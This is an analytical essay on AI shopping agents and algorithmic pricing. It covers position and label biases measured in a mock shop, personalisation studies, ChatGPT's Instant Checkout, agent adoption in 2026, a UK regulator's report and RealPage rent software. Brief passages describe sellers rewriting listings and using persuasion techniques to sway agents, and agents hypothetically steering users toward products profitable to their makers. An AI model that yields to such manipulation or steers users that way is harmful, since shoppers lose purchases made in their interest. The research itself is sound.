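*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop called ACES to find out what the defaults are. The shop sold fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. Each category had eight real products, displayed in two rows of four. The agent looked at a screenshot of the page, explained its reasoning and put one product in the basket. It could not scroll or read customer reviews.

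The researchers told the agent that the buyer had no particular requirements and that it should judge "what would work well for a typical person". In one set of trials, they shuffled the products' positions 1,000 times per category and counted how often the agent picked each product. In another, they also randomly raised or lowered prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to randomly chosen listings. Over thousands of trials, random assignment gives each position and label to good and bad products about equally often. This makes it possible to separate a product's appeal from its place on the page, which ordinary sales records cannot do.

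The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices among a fixed set of options. It gives each product $j$ a score:

$$U_j = \text{position}_j + \text{labels}_j + \beta_p \ln(\text{price}_j) + \beta_r\,\text{rating}_j + \beta_n \ln(\text{reviews}_j) + \theta_j$$

The $\beta$s are weights, and $\theta_j$ covers everything else about the product, such as its brand. The chance that the agent picks product $j$ is

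$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

Only differences between scores matter. Adding 1 to a product's score multiplies the odds that the agent picks it by about 2.7.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, a place in the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score when the buyer is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The four columns, from left to right, add 1.122, 0.019, −0.013 and 0. If all eight products are identical, everything except position cancels out. The top-left product then has a value of $e^{1.045+1.122} \approx 8.73$ and the bottom-right product a value of $e^0 = 1$. The eight values add up to about 23.36, and dividing each by that total gives these chances:

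| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Bottom row | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

An agent unaffected by position would pick each product 12.5% of the time. The other two models in the main tests picked most often from different positions. For the top row, the same calculation gives 27% for the second column with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% for the third column with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

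Position bias makes people's purchases more alike if a shop shows everyone the same page, but not if it shuffles the listings for each customer. With shuffling, the favourite spot goes to a different product each time, so identical products sell equally and the concentration index (HHI) is 0.125. With the same page for everyone, the top-left product takes 37% of sales and the index rises to about 0.21. Whoever arranges the page therefore has a great deal of influence over what agents buy.

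### Favourite products and sudden changes

Even when product positions were shuffled, the agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely. Different models favoured different products, which limits how far demand can converge. If everyone used one agent that always bought the same lamp, the HHI for lamps would be 1. With three equally popular agents, each always buying a lamp the others did not, it would be about 0.33. If buyers chose for themselves and split evenly among eight lamps, it would be 0.125. In this example, competition between agents restores only part of the variety.

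The favourites also changed when the model was updated. During the research, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, and Allouah and colleagues ran the trials again. The most popular office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of share in its category, although nothing about the products had changed.

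A concentration index can miss this kind of harm. If one of the three agents above switched to a lamp that nobody had been buying, the HHI would stay at 0.33, but a third of the market would move from one manufacturer to another. Changes in fashion among human buyers can also ruin a manufacturer, but they usually happen more slowly than a software update can change an agent's choices.

### Labels, ratings and rewritten titles

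All three models preferred products with lower prices, better ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would, but they differed in how much weight they gave each. The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
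| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose products labeled as ads and much more likely to choose those endorsed by the shop, even though the researchers had assigned both labels at random. The endorsement had an even larger effect when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, raising a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 56% and 73%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was choosing, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could more than double its price without losing sales.

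Sellers can influence the agents too. The researchers picked one product in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title without inventing any features. The new title made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the cases, but the gains were large in the rest. An Aothia desk mat gained 21.8 percentage points of market share when GPT-4.1 was also the buyer, 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and a statistically insignificant 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller changed its title in each test. If all eight did so, the gains might largely cancel out, and the sellers would have spent money for little change in market share.

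### Newer models

The models in these tests are now old, and when Allouah and colleagues compared the models with their predecessors, some faults were already disappearing. In one test, all eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one in 63.7% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 0.5%. Models sometimes dismissed the better offer as a pricing error. But Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7 when one listing had a slightly higher rating, failing to pick it in 28.7% of trials, compared with 6.7%.

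The team last revised the paper in December 2025. In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues cover Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again conclude that models differ in what they buy and which positions they favour, that demand may concentrate on a few sellers, and that a platform's endorsement helps a product while a "Sponsored" label hurts it.

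Position bias may matter less when agents reason for longer. The original tests left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because shoppers would want a quick response. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models at different levels of reasoning effort with field data on human shoppers. Over 7,000 sessions, the agents searched more extensively than people, and a listing's rank had less effect on whether they inspected it. Position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. The 37% in the worked example therefore applies to a quick agent, and a slower one may well be less biased against the bottom-right product. Whether shoppers get the slower agent depends partly on whether companies will pay for the extra computing.

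Persuasive wording still works on newer models. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* reports tests of 19 influence techniques from advertising and communication research in product comparison articles. All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, were susceptible. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that agents' choices were strongly biased, even though agents lack the cognitive limits that shape human biases.

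### Would everyone get the same toothpaste?

In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues asked the same question a thousand times on behalf of the same "typical person", so an agent that kept giving the same answer was at least being consistent. A human assistant with those instructions might also buy the same toothpaste every time. The concentration in the agents' choices is therefore not a reliable forecast of what people will buy. The researchers did not test people, so their results cannot show whether agents concentrate demand more than human shoppers or a bestseller list would. To test for homogenisation, researchers would have to vary the buyers the agents shop for.

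Clear instructions changed the agents' choices substantially. When the prompt specified a budget, a colour or a brand, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always complied, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials. The researchers also tested a prompt that told the agent to ignore position and said the user was price sensitive. Under the standard instructions, a 10% price cut raised the odds that GPT-4.1 would pick a product by about 18%. With the additions, it raised them by 165%, and the "Overall Pick" label lost almost all its effect. Position still mattered, but with identical products the top-left share would fall from 37% to 26%. The remark about price probably caused most of the change, because telling GPT-4.1 only to ignore position had made no significant difference.

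However, few people will write a careful brief for toothpaste, and an agent that remembers its user might not need one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *APeB* with 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform that combines videos with a shop. In each session, a real person searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within half an hour. They gave language models a list of the products that person had viewed, about 14 on average, and asked which one the person had bought. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-5.2's first guess was right.

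| What the model knew | No history | 60 records of past behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| An early, vague search | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| The last, specific search | 33.4% | 37.4% |

A vague search might be "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and a specific one "oversized long-sleeve". Adding the shopper's history to a vague search improved the score by less than 2 points, while replacing the vague search with the specific one improved it by nearly 10. The histories contained useful information, but the language models were poor at extracting it. A conventional search model trained on such data went from 14.1% to 25.9% on vague searches when it could use the histories. Letting GPT-5.2 look up information in several steps raised its score on specific searches to 43.3% but hardly helped with vague ones.

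An agent can't count on being given a specific search. These shoppers arrived at theirs by looking at products and working out what they wanted. Someone who delegates with a vague first request skips that process, so the agent has to guess what they would have discovered. This affects the person's agency as much as it affects variety, because some of their aims may only have formed during the search.

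These tests were deliberately difficult because the alternatives were products the shopper had also considered. When the alternatives were random products, GPT-5.2 identified the purchase 95.9% of the time, even from a vague search. A wrong guess may also be a good purchase, since the person had looked at all the options. Guessing wrong doesn't necessarily reduce variety either, since an agent could miss every user's favourite shirt and still buy a different shirt for each user.

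In *SimPersona*, Zanjani Foumani, Castelo and colleagues (2026), working at Shopify, which runs software for online shops, observe that shopping agents often behave like a single "average buyer". They sorted real customers into types based on their browsing and trained an agent to act like each type. On 42 shops not used in training, the agent's conversion rates (the shares of visits that end in a purchase) had 78% alignment with those of real buyers. Training can therefore restore differences between groups of buyers, but a type doesn't capture all the differences between the people in it. Matching how often people buy is also easier than matching what they buy.

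People with unusual tastes are likely to gain least from personalisation, as they do from recommenders that favour popular items. Reusens and colleagues point to evidence that language models follow an assigned profile less consistently when its preferences are uncommon. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that a person's own agent could build a fuller picture by combining records from several platforms, each of which covers only part of that person's life. But more data may not solve the problem, since Yang and colleagues found that simply giving models more history brought limited benefit.

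Describing oneself to a shopping agent can also reveal how much one would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for headphones on behalf of fictional consumers, such as a consultant who often takes long flights, using descriptions that gave no dollar figure. A second AI model read the conversation between the buyer's agent and the seller's agent and estimated the most that the consumer would pay. The researchers had designed the consumers to have limits between $50 and $500. The estimate rose by about a dollar for every extra dollar in the limit, and the average error was $48. When the agent knew a confidential budget but nothing about the person, the estimate rose by 21 cents per dollar.

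Deleting every phrase that gave away the character's job or lifestyle hardly helped, because the way the agent shopped was revealing enough. This shows that agents shop differently for different people, which is good for variety. But a seller that made the same estimate during a conversation could charge each buyer accordingly. Buyers may then have to choose between an agent that knows them well and one that reveals little to sellers.

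### Platforms and sellers with the same target

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) takes the more pessimistic view of these markets. It argues that a sales trick that works on one shopper fails on another because people differ, but that if millions of shoppers share an agent, a trick that works once will keep working.

The paper tests this in a simulation with six sellers, one platform and one AI agent whose biases roughly match the ACES measurements. The platform decides whether to rank products by quality, by how much sellers pay, or by a mix of the two. Sellers decide how much to pay and how far to tailor their descriptions to the agent. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, favouring the choices that have earned them more. Consumer surplus here means the quality of the purchased product minus its price.

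| Who adapts to the agent | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the platform ranks by quality) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers gain when only sellers adapt, because sellers of better products have higher margins and can spend more on their descriptions, so a polished description tends to come with a good product. Once the platform sells its top positions, sellers of weak products can buy the positions that the agent overrates, and consumers lose. This can happen without the platform and sellers making an agreement or even communicating, so the harm is hard to tackle under competition laws aimed at coordination.

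The 37.1% loss is measured against a platform that ranks purely by quality, so it does not estimate what consumers would lose if agents replaced human shoppers. Real shops already sell prominent positions, and people also favour the top of the page. The simulated agent never improves, although its maker would have good reason to fix it. Most of the harm comes from position bias, which causes a 29.4% loss on its own. If Wadi and Ma are right that more reasoning weakens position effects, it should reduce this harm too. Not all agents share the same weaknesses, as the desk mat's uneven gains showed.

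Hadfield and Koh explain that prices still reflect what people want if there are many buyers and their agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. One agent might pay too much for noise cancellation and another too little, with no overall effect on headphone prices. But if most agents overrate products with an "Overall Pick" label, the maker of a labeled product can raise its price even though buyers value it no more than before. Other firms may then make more products like it, because the higher price makes it seem that buyers value them more than they do.

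### Cheaper search and better matches

Agents also reduce the work of finding good deals. A person might compare three shops before giving up, while an agent can compare dozens. Hadfield and Koh expect lower search costs to intensify competition between sellers. They also cite theoretical work in which agents' mistaken choices push prices down, sometimes enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

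A buyer's search also produces information for other buyers. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) model a market in which each buyer checks whether a firm is suitable and later buyers learn from the results. They prove that making the same checks cheaper increases consumer surplus and improves what buyers learn in the long run.

Making the checks more thorough can backfire. For example, a customer's agent might ask a caterer about an unusual dietary requirement before booking. If the platform records only that the caterer failed a check, later customers cannot tell whether it lacked a suitable menu or was busy that day. A few such failures can lead customers to stop booking a caterer who would have suited most of them. In a simple version of the model, where one payment covers all the checks, the problem disappears if the platform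 records which check failed. The benefit of thorough checks therefore depends on what platforms record and share as well as on how good the agents are.

Guo and colleagues use a model to study who should make the final choice. It assumes that people who compare two products pay too much attention to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. Suppose a coffee machine is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $60, and the only alternative is a basic machine worth $40 that costs $30. The better machine costs twice as much but is worth two and a half times as much, so its quality stands out. The buyer chooses it and gets a machine worth $40 more to them than they paid.

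Now suppose an AI assistant shows the buyer the same machine, which competition has cut to $55, next to a middling one worth $80 that costs $42. The better machine costs 31% more but is worth only 25% more, so this time the price stands out. The buyer may choose the middling machine and gain $38, which is less than before and less than the $45 the better machine would now bring. The buyer would lose out even though the assistant ranked both products correctly. An agent that made the choice itself would have bought the better machine.

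In this model, people can do better by handing the decision to an AI agent than by making it themselves. But delegating can also raise prices, because buyers who underrate differences in quality hold down the price of good products, and an agent that values quality fully does not. The model also generously assumes that the AI knows exactly how much each buyer will pay for quality, when GPT-5.2 could rarely pick out the product a real shopper had bought.

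That assumption matters more for some purchases than for others. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which an AI "clone" searches for a match, such as a partner, on a person's behalf. The clone can search an unlimited population but represents the person with small errors. When a good match depends on enough characteristics, these errors add up, and the person would do better to meet only two candidates face to face. If the same reasoning applies to shopping, agents should do well at buying toilet paper, where few characteristics matter, and much worse at choosing a present for a friend.

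## ChatGPT's Instant Checkout and shoppers' willingness to delegate

How well an agent shops matters little if nobody lets it buy anything. In September 2025, OpenAI added Instant Checkout to ChatGPT so that people could buy products in the chatbot, but by the following March OpenAI had pulled back from the feature. Instant Checkout left the choice of product to shoppers and changed only where they paid, so its retreat doesn't prove that people refuse to delegate.

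### Six months of buying in the chat

OpenAI's launch post, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), describes how a purchase worked. A user typed a request such as "best running shoes under $100", and ChatGPT listed products from across the web. If the seller had joined the scheme, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, address and payment. ChatGPT passed these details to the seller, which charged the card, shipped the shoes and handled any returns. The payment authorisation covered only that seller and a specific amount, and users had to "explicitly confirm each step before any action is taken". The user still chose what to buy, while ChatGPT recommended products and took over some of the form-filling.

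At first, Instant Checkout let Americans buy single items from sellers on Etsy, an online market known for handmade goods. OpenAI promised that more than a million merchants using Shopify's software would follow soon. Walmart (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI in October, and from November it offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. In December, OpenAI (2025) announced that users of Instacart, a grocery delivery service, could fill a basket and pay for it in ChatGPT.

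Most of the promised merchants never went live on Instant Checkout. *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, cites a count of a dozen active Shopify merchants from The Information, a technology news site. Shopify told Forrester the number was closer to 30.

Sales were also low at the merchants that did join. An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that the feature had not produced many sales, although ChatGPT was sending Etsy useful traffic (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026). Walmart executive Daniel Danker called the results disappointing. Walmart's conversion rate was three times lower for products sold inside the chat than for products that required a click through to its site.

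In early March 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's staff had noticed people researching products in ChatGPT without buying them there. On 24 March, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) confirmed that merchants would now use their own checkouts, while OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find and compare products. OpenAI attributed the change to the first version's lack of "flexibility" for merchants. It did not mention the weak sales that Etsy and Walmart both acknowledged.

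### Why so few people bought

People who used Instant Checkout still made the decision themselves. They picked the shoes from a list and approved the order, just as they would have on a shop's website. So although a wish to keep the decision for themselves fits the pattern of heavy research and little buying, it is hard to see why it would put people off Instant Checkout. Walmart's figures have the same problem as evidence, since the shopper chose the product whether or not the sale took place in the chat. Walmart was also comparing two different selections of products, which may account for some of the gap.

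What psychologists call reactance, the urge to push back against a threat to one's freedom, seems a poor explanation for shoppers' reluctance to pay through ChatGPT. Reactance could lead people to resist a machine that seems to know what they want, as when a traveller turns down the hotel a program correctly predicted. But it should put people off ChatGPT's suggestions at least as much as its payment button, and people kept asking for suggestions.

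The product's limits explain more. Danker said customers feared that paying for items separately would bring five boxes instead of one, and many already had other things in their Walmart basket. In October 2025, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the feature would need live stock figures, coupons, loyalty schemes and store pick-up before it was ready. According to Modern Retail, it never reached that point. Forrester says chatbots sometimes showed out-of-stock products.

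The shortage of merchants must have held down total sales, but it can't explain the results at Etsy, which had millions of items available, or at Walmart.

Saved payment details may also have mattered. ChatGPT's paying subscribers could use the card OpenAI already had on file, but people on the free version might have to enter one. Walmart's site already had a regular customer's card, address and half-filled basket, so someone who went back there to pay may just have been avoiding a form.

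Retailers had their own reasons to want the checkout back. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer wants to show customers its other products and does not want to give someone else control of them. Walmart has since put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Shoppers who finish a purchase with Sparky are still subject to commercial influence, now from the retailer as well as the chatbot.

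These explanations have different implications for the fear of lost agency. If shoppers stayed away because they wanted to make their own decisions, there is less reason for that fear as long as they still want to. If they were avoiding a clumsy checkout, their reluctance is reassuring only until someone builds a better one. If merchants held the scheme back, consumers' wishes had little to do with the outcome. The evidence favours the clumsy checkout, followed by merchants' reluctance. But Instant Checkout was a poor test of whether shoppers want to keep control of their decisions, since it never offered to decide for them.

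### The 2026 holiday season

A better test began in September 2026, when Meta introduced an agent called Muse. Muse shops and pays through a shop's ordinary web pages, so the merchant doesn't have to sign up for anything. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks orders placed by agents at the many shops that use Forter's fraud-prevention software. In the week of 7 September, agents placed 15% of their orders through shops' own pages and the rest through special connections such as the one OpenAI built for Instant Checkout. By the week of 23 November, the share placed through shops' own pages had risen to 80%, and Muse alone accounted for 53% of all agents' orders.

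Over the Thanksgiving shopping period, agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network as in the 2025 peak season. This growth suggests that the technical limits had been holding people back. ChatGPT still accounted for 18% of agents' orders in the week of 23 November, through the connection OpenAI had built, so OpenAI's retreat did not end buying through the chatbot. However, Forter has an interest in the subject, since it advises shops to let agents in and sells software for judging which orders to trust.

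However, this growth began from a very small base. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts agents' share at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. If that figure and Forter's growth rate describe similar shops, the share a year earlier was roughly one in a million. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts the share less precisely, at under 1% of transactions, and attributes it to caution about delegating. That explanation is plausible, but Muse had been available for only about two months, and many shoppers may never have tried it.

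The few people who did delegate used agents for some large purchases. Orders placed by agents averaged $218 during the season, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. Over the 90 days to 29 November, 28% of agents' orders were for more than $200. Early users may have been wealthier than other shoppers, or may have used agents mainly for tedious purchases such as travel, where the average order was $509. An order placed by an agent also does not prove that the agent made the choice, because a person can tell it to buy a particular shoe in a particular size.

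Far more people used AI earlier in the shopping process. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American shopping sites through links from AI services rose 91% in a year. They rose 1,373% over two years, so they grew nearly eightfold in the first year and less than doubled in the second. In 2026, these visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. Adobe sells software for marketing to people and AI agents, but its figures come from recorded visits, which are more reliable than shoppers' own accounts of their behavior.

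Surveys are useful mainly because they separate the stages. Forrester, which sells companies advice on where to invest, asked about them in its own research. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* reported the results of a survey of 501 Australians by Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers.

| Stage | What people said | Survey |
|---|---|---|
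| Research | 35% of Generation Z, 32% of millennials and 23% of Generation X had looked for products with ChatGPT in the past month (American adults online, December 2025) | Forrester |
| Research | 20% start their shopping with AI (Australia, 2026) | Salesforce, in Dynamic Business |
| Recommendation | 78% trust the recommendations they get from AI (Australia, 2026) | Salesforce, in Dynamic Business |
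| Payment | Buying inside a chatbot was the least common use among regular users (United States, United Kingdom and Canada, March 2026) | Forrester |

In the Salesforce survey, 37% of people also said they had tried a personal AI agent. Given the rate of one order in 6,150, most of them must have been experimenting with an agent or using it for something other than paying. The trust figure also needs careful interpretation, because people can say they trust a recommendation and still check it.

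*Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026), a survey by the trade publication PYMNTS, found that people who relied heavily on AI for their Black Friday shopping expected to spend 46% more than average. The figure reflects planned rather than actual spending, and people with many presents to buy already have more reason to ask for help.

### Whoever makes the shortlist

Shoppers can make the payment themselves and still delegate most of the choice. Suppose a shop sells 100 kettles and a chatbot shows a buyer five. Even if the buyer compares those five carefully before picking one, they reject only four kettles, after the chatbot has already rejected 95. An agent that also chose and paid would have made only those four additional rejections.

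The effect on variety can also be large. If many buyers choose freely among 100 kettles and spread their purchases evenly, the concentration index (HHI) is 0.01. If the chatbot shows everyone the same five and purchases are spread evenly among those, the index is 0.2, even though every buyer still makes the final decision. A buyer who dislikes all five can ask for more, but this safeguard only helps someone who suspects that a better kettle exists.

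Shops and search engines have always drawn up shortlists too. OpenAI promotes its shopping features as a way to avoid jumping between browser tabs and reading multiple "best of" lists. That saves time, but by opening those tabs the shopper also saw shortlists from several people with different interests and mistakes. A chatbot that merges these lists into one answer may combine the knowledge behind them, or it may present a single point of view without showing that the sources disagreed.

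Companies can get onto the shortlist in new ways. OpenAI said at the launch that its product results were unsponsored and that Instant Checkout items got no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI earned a fee on each completed purchase, so it had a financial interest in who made the sale, even if it had none in which product the person bought.

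Since the retreat, merchants have been able to send OpenAI their product data and promotions directly, and Target, Best Buy, Sephora and other large retailers do so. Forter advises shops that agents choose from the prices, stock and product details they can read. An agent may therefore miss a good kettle if the shop's website is badly organised. Some traditional advertising, however, may become less effective. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) notes that bots are less susceptible than people to advertising designed for human eyes.

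Adobe's figures offer some evidence that people keep looking after the chatbot has answered. Visitors who came from AI services spent 94% more time on shopping sites than other visitors and viewed 47% more pages. They seem to have still been thinking about what to buy, although in a shop that the chatbot had suggested. Adobe also counted only people who clicked a link, so its figures leave out those who accepted an answer and went to the shop later by themselves.

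The high conversion rate doesn't measure the chatbot's influence either. People who ask a chatbot about a particular washing machine may already be close to buying one. On Netflix, accurate prediction accounted for about half of the apparent effect of a recommendation. OpenAI is in the best position to test ChatGPT's influence properly, by varying its shortlists at random and tracking what people then buy.

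### The regulator's view of fuller delegation

In the same month as OpenAI's retreat, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, published *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). The report considers what might happen if people delegate more to AI. It describes today's shopping agents as narrow tools that search, compare and take simple actions once the user confirms them.

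The CMA expects over-reliance to develop gradually. People who delegate for a long time may defer too readily to the agent and become less able to check its work or step in. They may then lose agency, missing its errors or not noticing that it buys things they wouldn't have wanted. The CMA presents this as a risk and doesn't measure how fast it happens. It thinks clear limits, prompts and ways to override the agent could reduce the risk.

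Steering could reduce people's agency even if they lose no skill. The company behind an agent may earn more from some products than others, and an agent that knows its user well could push those products in ways that are hard to see. Users may also find it hard to switch to a rival if they can't take with them the record of their preferences that an agent has built up over years. The CMA therefore wants people to be able to move their data and agents to work across different companies' services. It holds that existing consumer law covers AI that misleads or pressures customers, and it argues against sweeping new regulation.

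The CMA is equally interested in the possible benefits to consumers. Comparing tariffs, switching providers, cancelling subscriptions and pursuing complaints take time and concentration, and the people with the least of either tend to get the worst deals. The CMA imagines an agent that monitors a household's bills, looks for better offers on energy, insurance and broadband, and makes the switches the user has approved.

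Someone who has stayed with an expensive energy supplier for ten years because the tariffs are bewildering is formally free to switch but has never been able to use that freedom. An agent could let them use it, and they would not lose the skill of comparing tariffs because they never had it. A neighbour who compares tariffs every autumn has that skill to lose and would gain less from delegating.

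The person who gains most is also least able to tell whether the agent has picked a good tariff or a profitable one. The CMA wants agents to get confirmation before high-risk actions, but this protects only people who can judge what they are confirming. For everyone else, the CMA's other suggestions probably matter more, including records that let someone check what the agent did, disclosure of its commercial ties, and clear liability when it exceeds its instructions.

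## Rent-setting software and the landlord's decision

Landlords use rent-setting software to decide what to charge tenants, unlike a shopping agent, which acts for the buyer. The best-documented example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. White House economists (2024) estimated that landlords use it to price nearly one in four flats in American apartment buildings. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords were using the software to coordinate when they should have been competing.

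### From rivals' leases to a recommended rent

RealPage has not published exactly how it calculates rents. The fullest description is in the government's complaint, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint focuses on two programs, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management.

Landlords who use either program send RealPage nightly updates on every lease, including the rent after discounts, the length of the lease, and how many people have visited or applied. RealPage also collects data through its other products, such as its bookkeeping software. It has data on more than 16 million homes, although the two pricing programs cover only about 3 million. A landlord who sets rents by hand but uses RealPage's bookkeeping software may be supplying data that helps set rents at nearby buildings.

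Each night, the software works out a rent for every floor plan in a building, such as its two-bedroom flats:

1. It picks out similar buildings nearby and uses their signed leases to calculate the lowest and highest rents in the local market. It never recommends a rent below the lowest, but it can recommend one above the highest.
2. It forecasts how many flats will fall vacant and how many people will apply. If the building is signing leases faster or more slowly than forecast, the software recommends a change in rent.
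3. If rivals' rents have risen, it recommends an increase to keep the building's place in the market, even when the building's own supply and demand are in balance.
4. To decide the size of the change, it estimates how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent. Data from rival buildings go into this estimate too.

A manager then reviews the figure and enters a rent for the floor plan, which the software turns into a price for each flat and each length of lease. The software also adjusts these prices to keep too many leases from ending at once, since a landlord with many empty flats may have to cut rents. If many leases already end in twelve months' time, it raises the price of a twelve-month lease. It does not lower the price of leases that end in months when few others do.

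RealPage strongly recommends a setting that bases this last adjustment partly on how many rival landlords' flats will become available. The adjustment happens whether or not the manager accepted the recommended rent. According to the complaint, a landlord who used this setting and overrode every recommendation would still charge rents influenced by rivals' private data.

### Accepting and declining

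Managers could reject the rents RealPage recommended, but the Justice Department alleges that the company made rejecting them harder than accepting them. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes a screen that offered a manager two choices, "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates". RealPage also encouraged landlords to turn on "auto-accept", which approved recommendations without anyone looking at them. A manager could accept a recommendation without having to persuade anyone, but the software could refer a rejection to a RealPage pricing adviser or to a revenue manager at the landlord's head office.

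How often managers accepted the software's recommendations is disputed. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a report by ProPublica, a news organisation, that managers took the recommended rent 80 to 90% of the time. RealPage emphasises that landlords may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations, while the Justice Department alleges that many had in effect handed their pricing over to RealPage. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that the two sides settled without testimony or a trial, so that case produced no finding on who is right.

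Even an undisputed acceptance rate wouldn't show whether managers agreed with the software's recommendations or just found it too much trouble to decline them. Rejections are also ambiguous, since a manager who is advised to charge $1,600 and charges $1,590 has overridden the software without making much of an independent decision.

One court did treat the overrides as important, in a separate class action that renters brought against RealPage and many of its customers. Courts treat ordinary price-fixing as illegal in itself, but under the "rule of reason" they weigh an arrangement's harms against its benefits, which makes a case harder for plaintiffs to win. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the judge chose the rule of reason partly because landlords had not fully delegated their pricing. The judge's other reasons were that the landlords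 had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly and had no means of enforcing a conspiracy.

### Two landlords with the same adviser

An invented example shows why it matters that rivals share an adviser. Two landlords each own 100 similar flats in the same neighbourhood, and each can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month. The table shows what one of them earns.

| This landlord charges | If the other charges $1,500 | If the other charges $1,600 |
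|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $142,500 (95 flats let) | $150,000 (100 let) |
| $1,600 | $136,000 (85 let) | $147,200 (92 let) |

Each landlord earns more by charging $1,500 than $1,600. The difference is $6,500 if the other landlord charges $1,500, and $2,800 if the other charges $1,600. Two landlords who decide separately will therefore both charge $1,500 and earn $142,500 each. If they both follow a program that recommends $1,600, each earns $4,700 more, their tenants pay an extra $100 a month, and six more flats stand empty.

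The landlords never have to speak to each other. Either could ignore the advice and undercut the other, earning an extra $2,800 in the first month. But if the other landlord then drops to $1,500 as well, both lose the $4,700 in every month that follows. Software that recalculates rents every night could make that drop happen quickly, so a landlord who thinks ahead has a reason to keep following the advice.

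Landlords do not have to follow the software's advice every time. If two landlords each accept 85% of its recommendations, and each declines independently of the other, both follow it about 72% of the time.

This result also depends on how the software estimates the loss of tenants after a rent increase. A program that calculated the best rent for each landlord, taking the other's rent as given, would recommend $1,500 even if both landlords used it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), using estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, reports that when a typical building alone raises its rent by 1%, demand for its flats falls by about 4.8%, because tenants can go to a rival. If all buildings raise their rents by 1% together, demand falls by only about 1.9%. Software that used the second number would recommend higher rents, but Calder-Wang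 and Kim could not establish which number RealPage's software uses.

These estimates also suggest that any coordinated increase in a real market should be much smaller than the example's $100. In the example, the landlords lose only about 3% of their tenants when they jointly raise rents by nearly 7%. At the council's figure, they would lose about 13%, and their income from rent would fall.

### What happened to rents and vacancies

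Calder-Wang and Kim used data from 2005 to 2019 to look for such an increase. By the end of that period, the data covered more than 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. They searched old conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and all 20 of the largest management companies had adopted the software.

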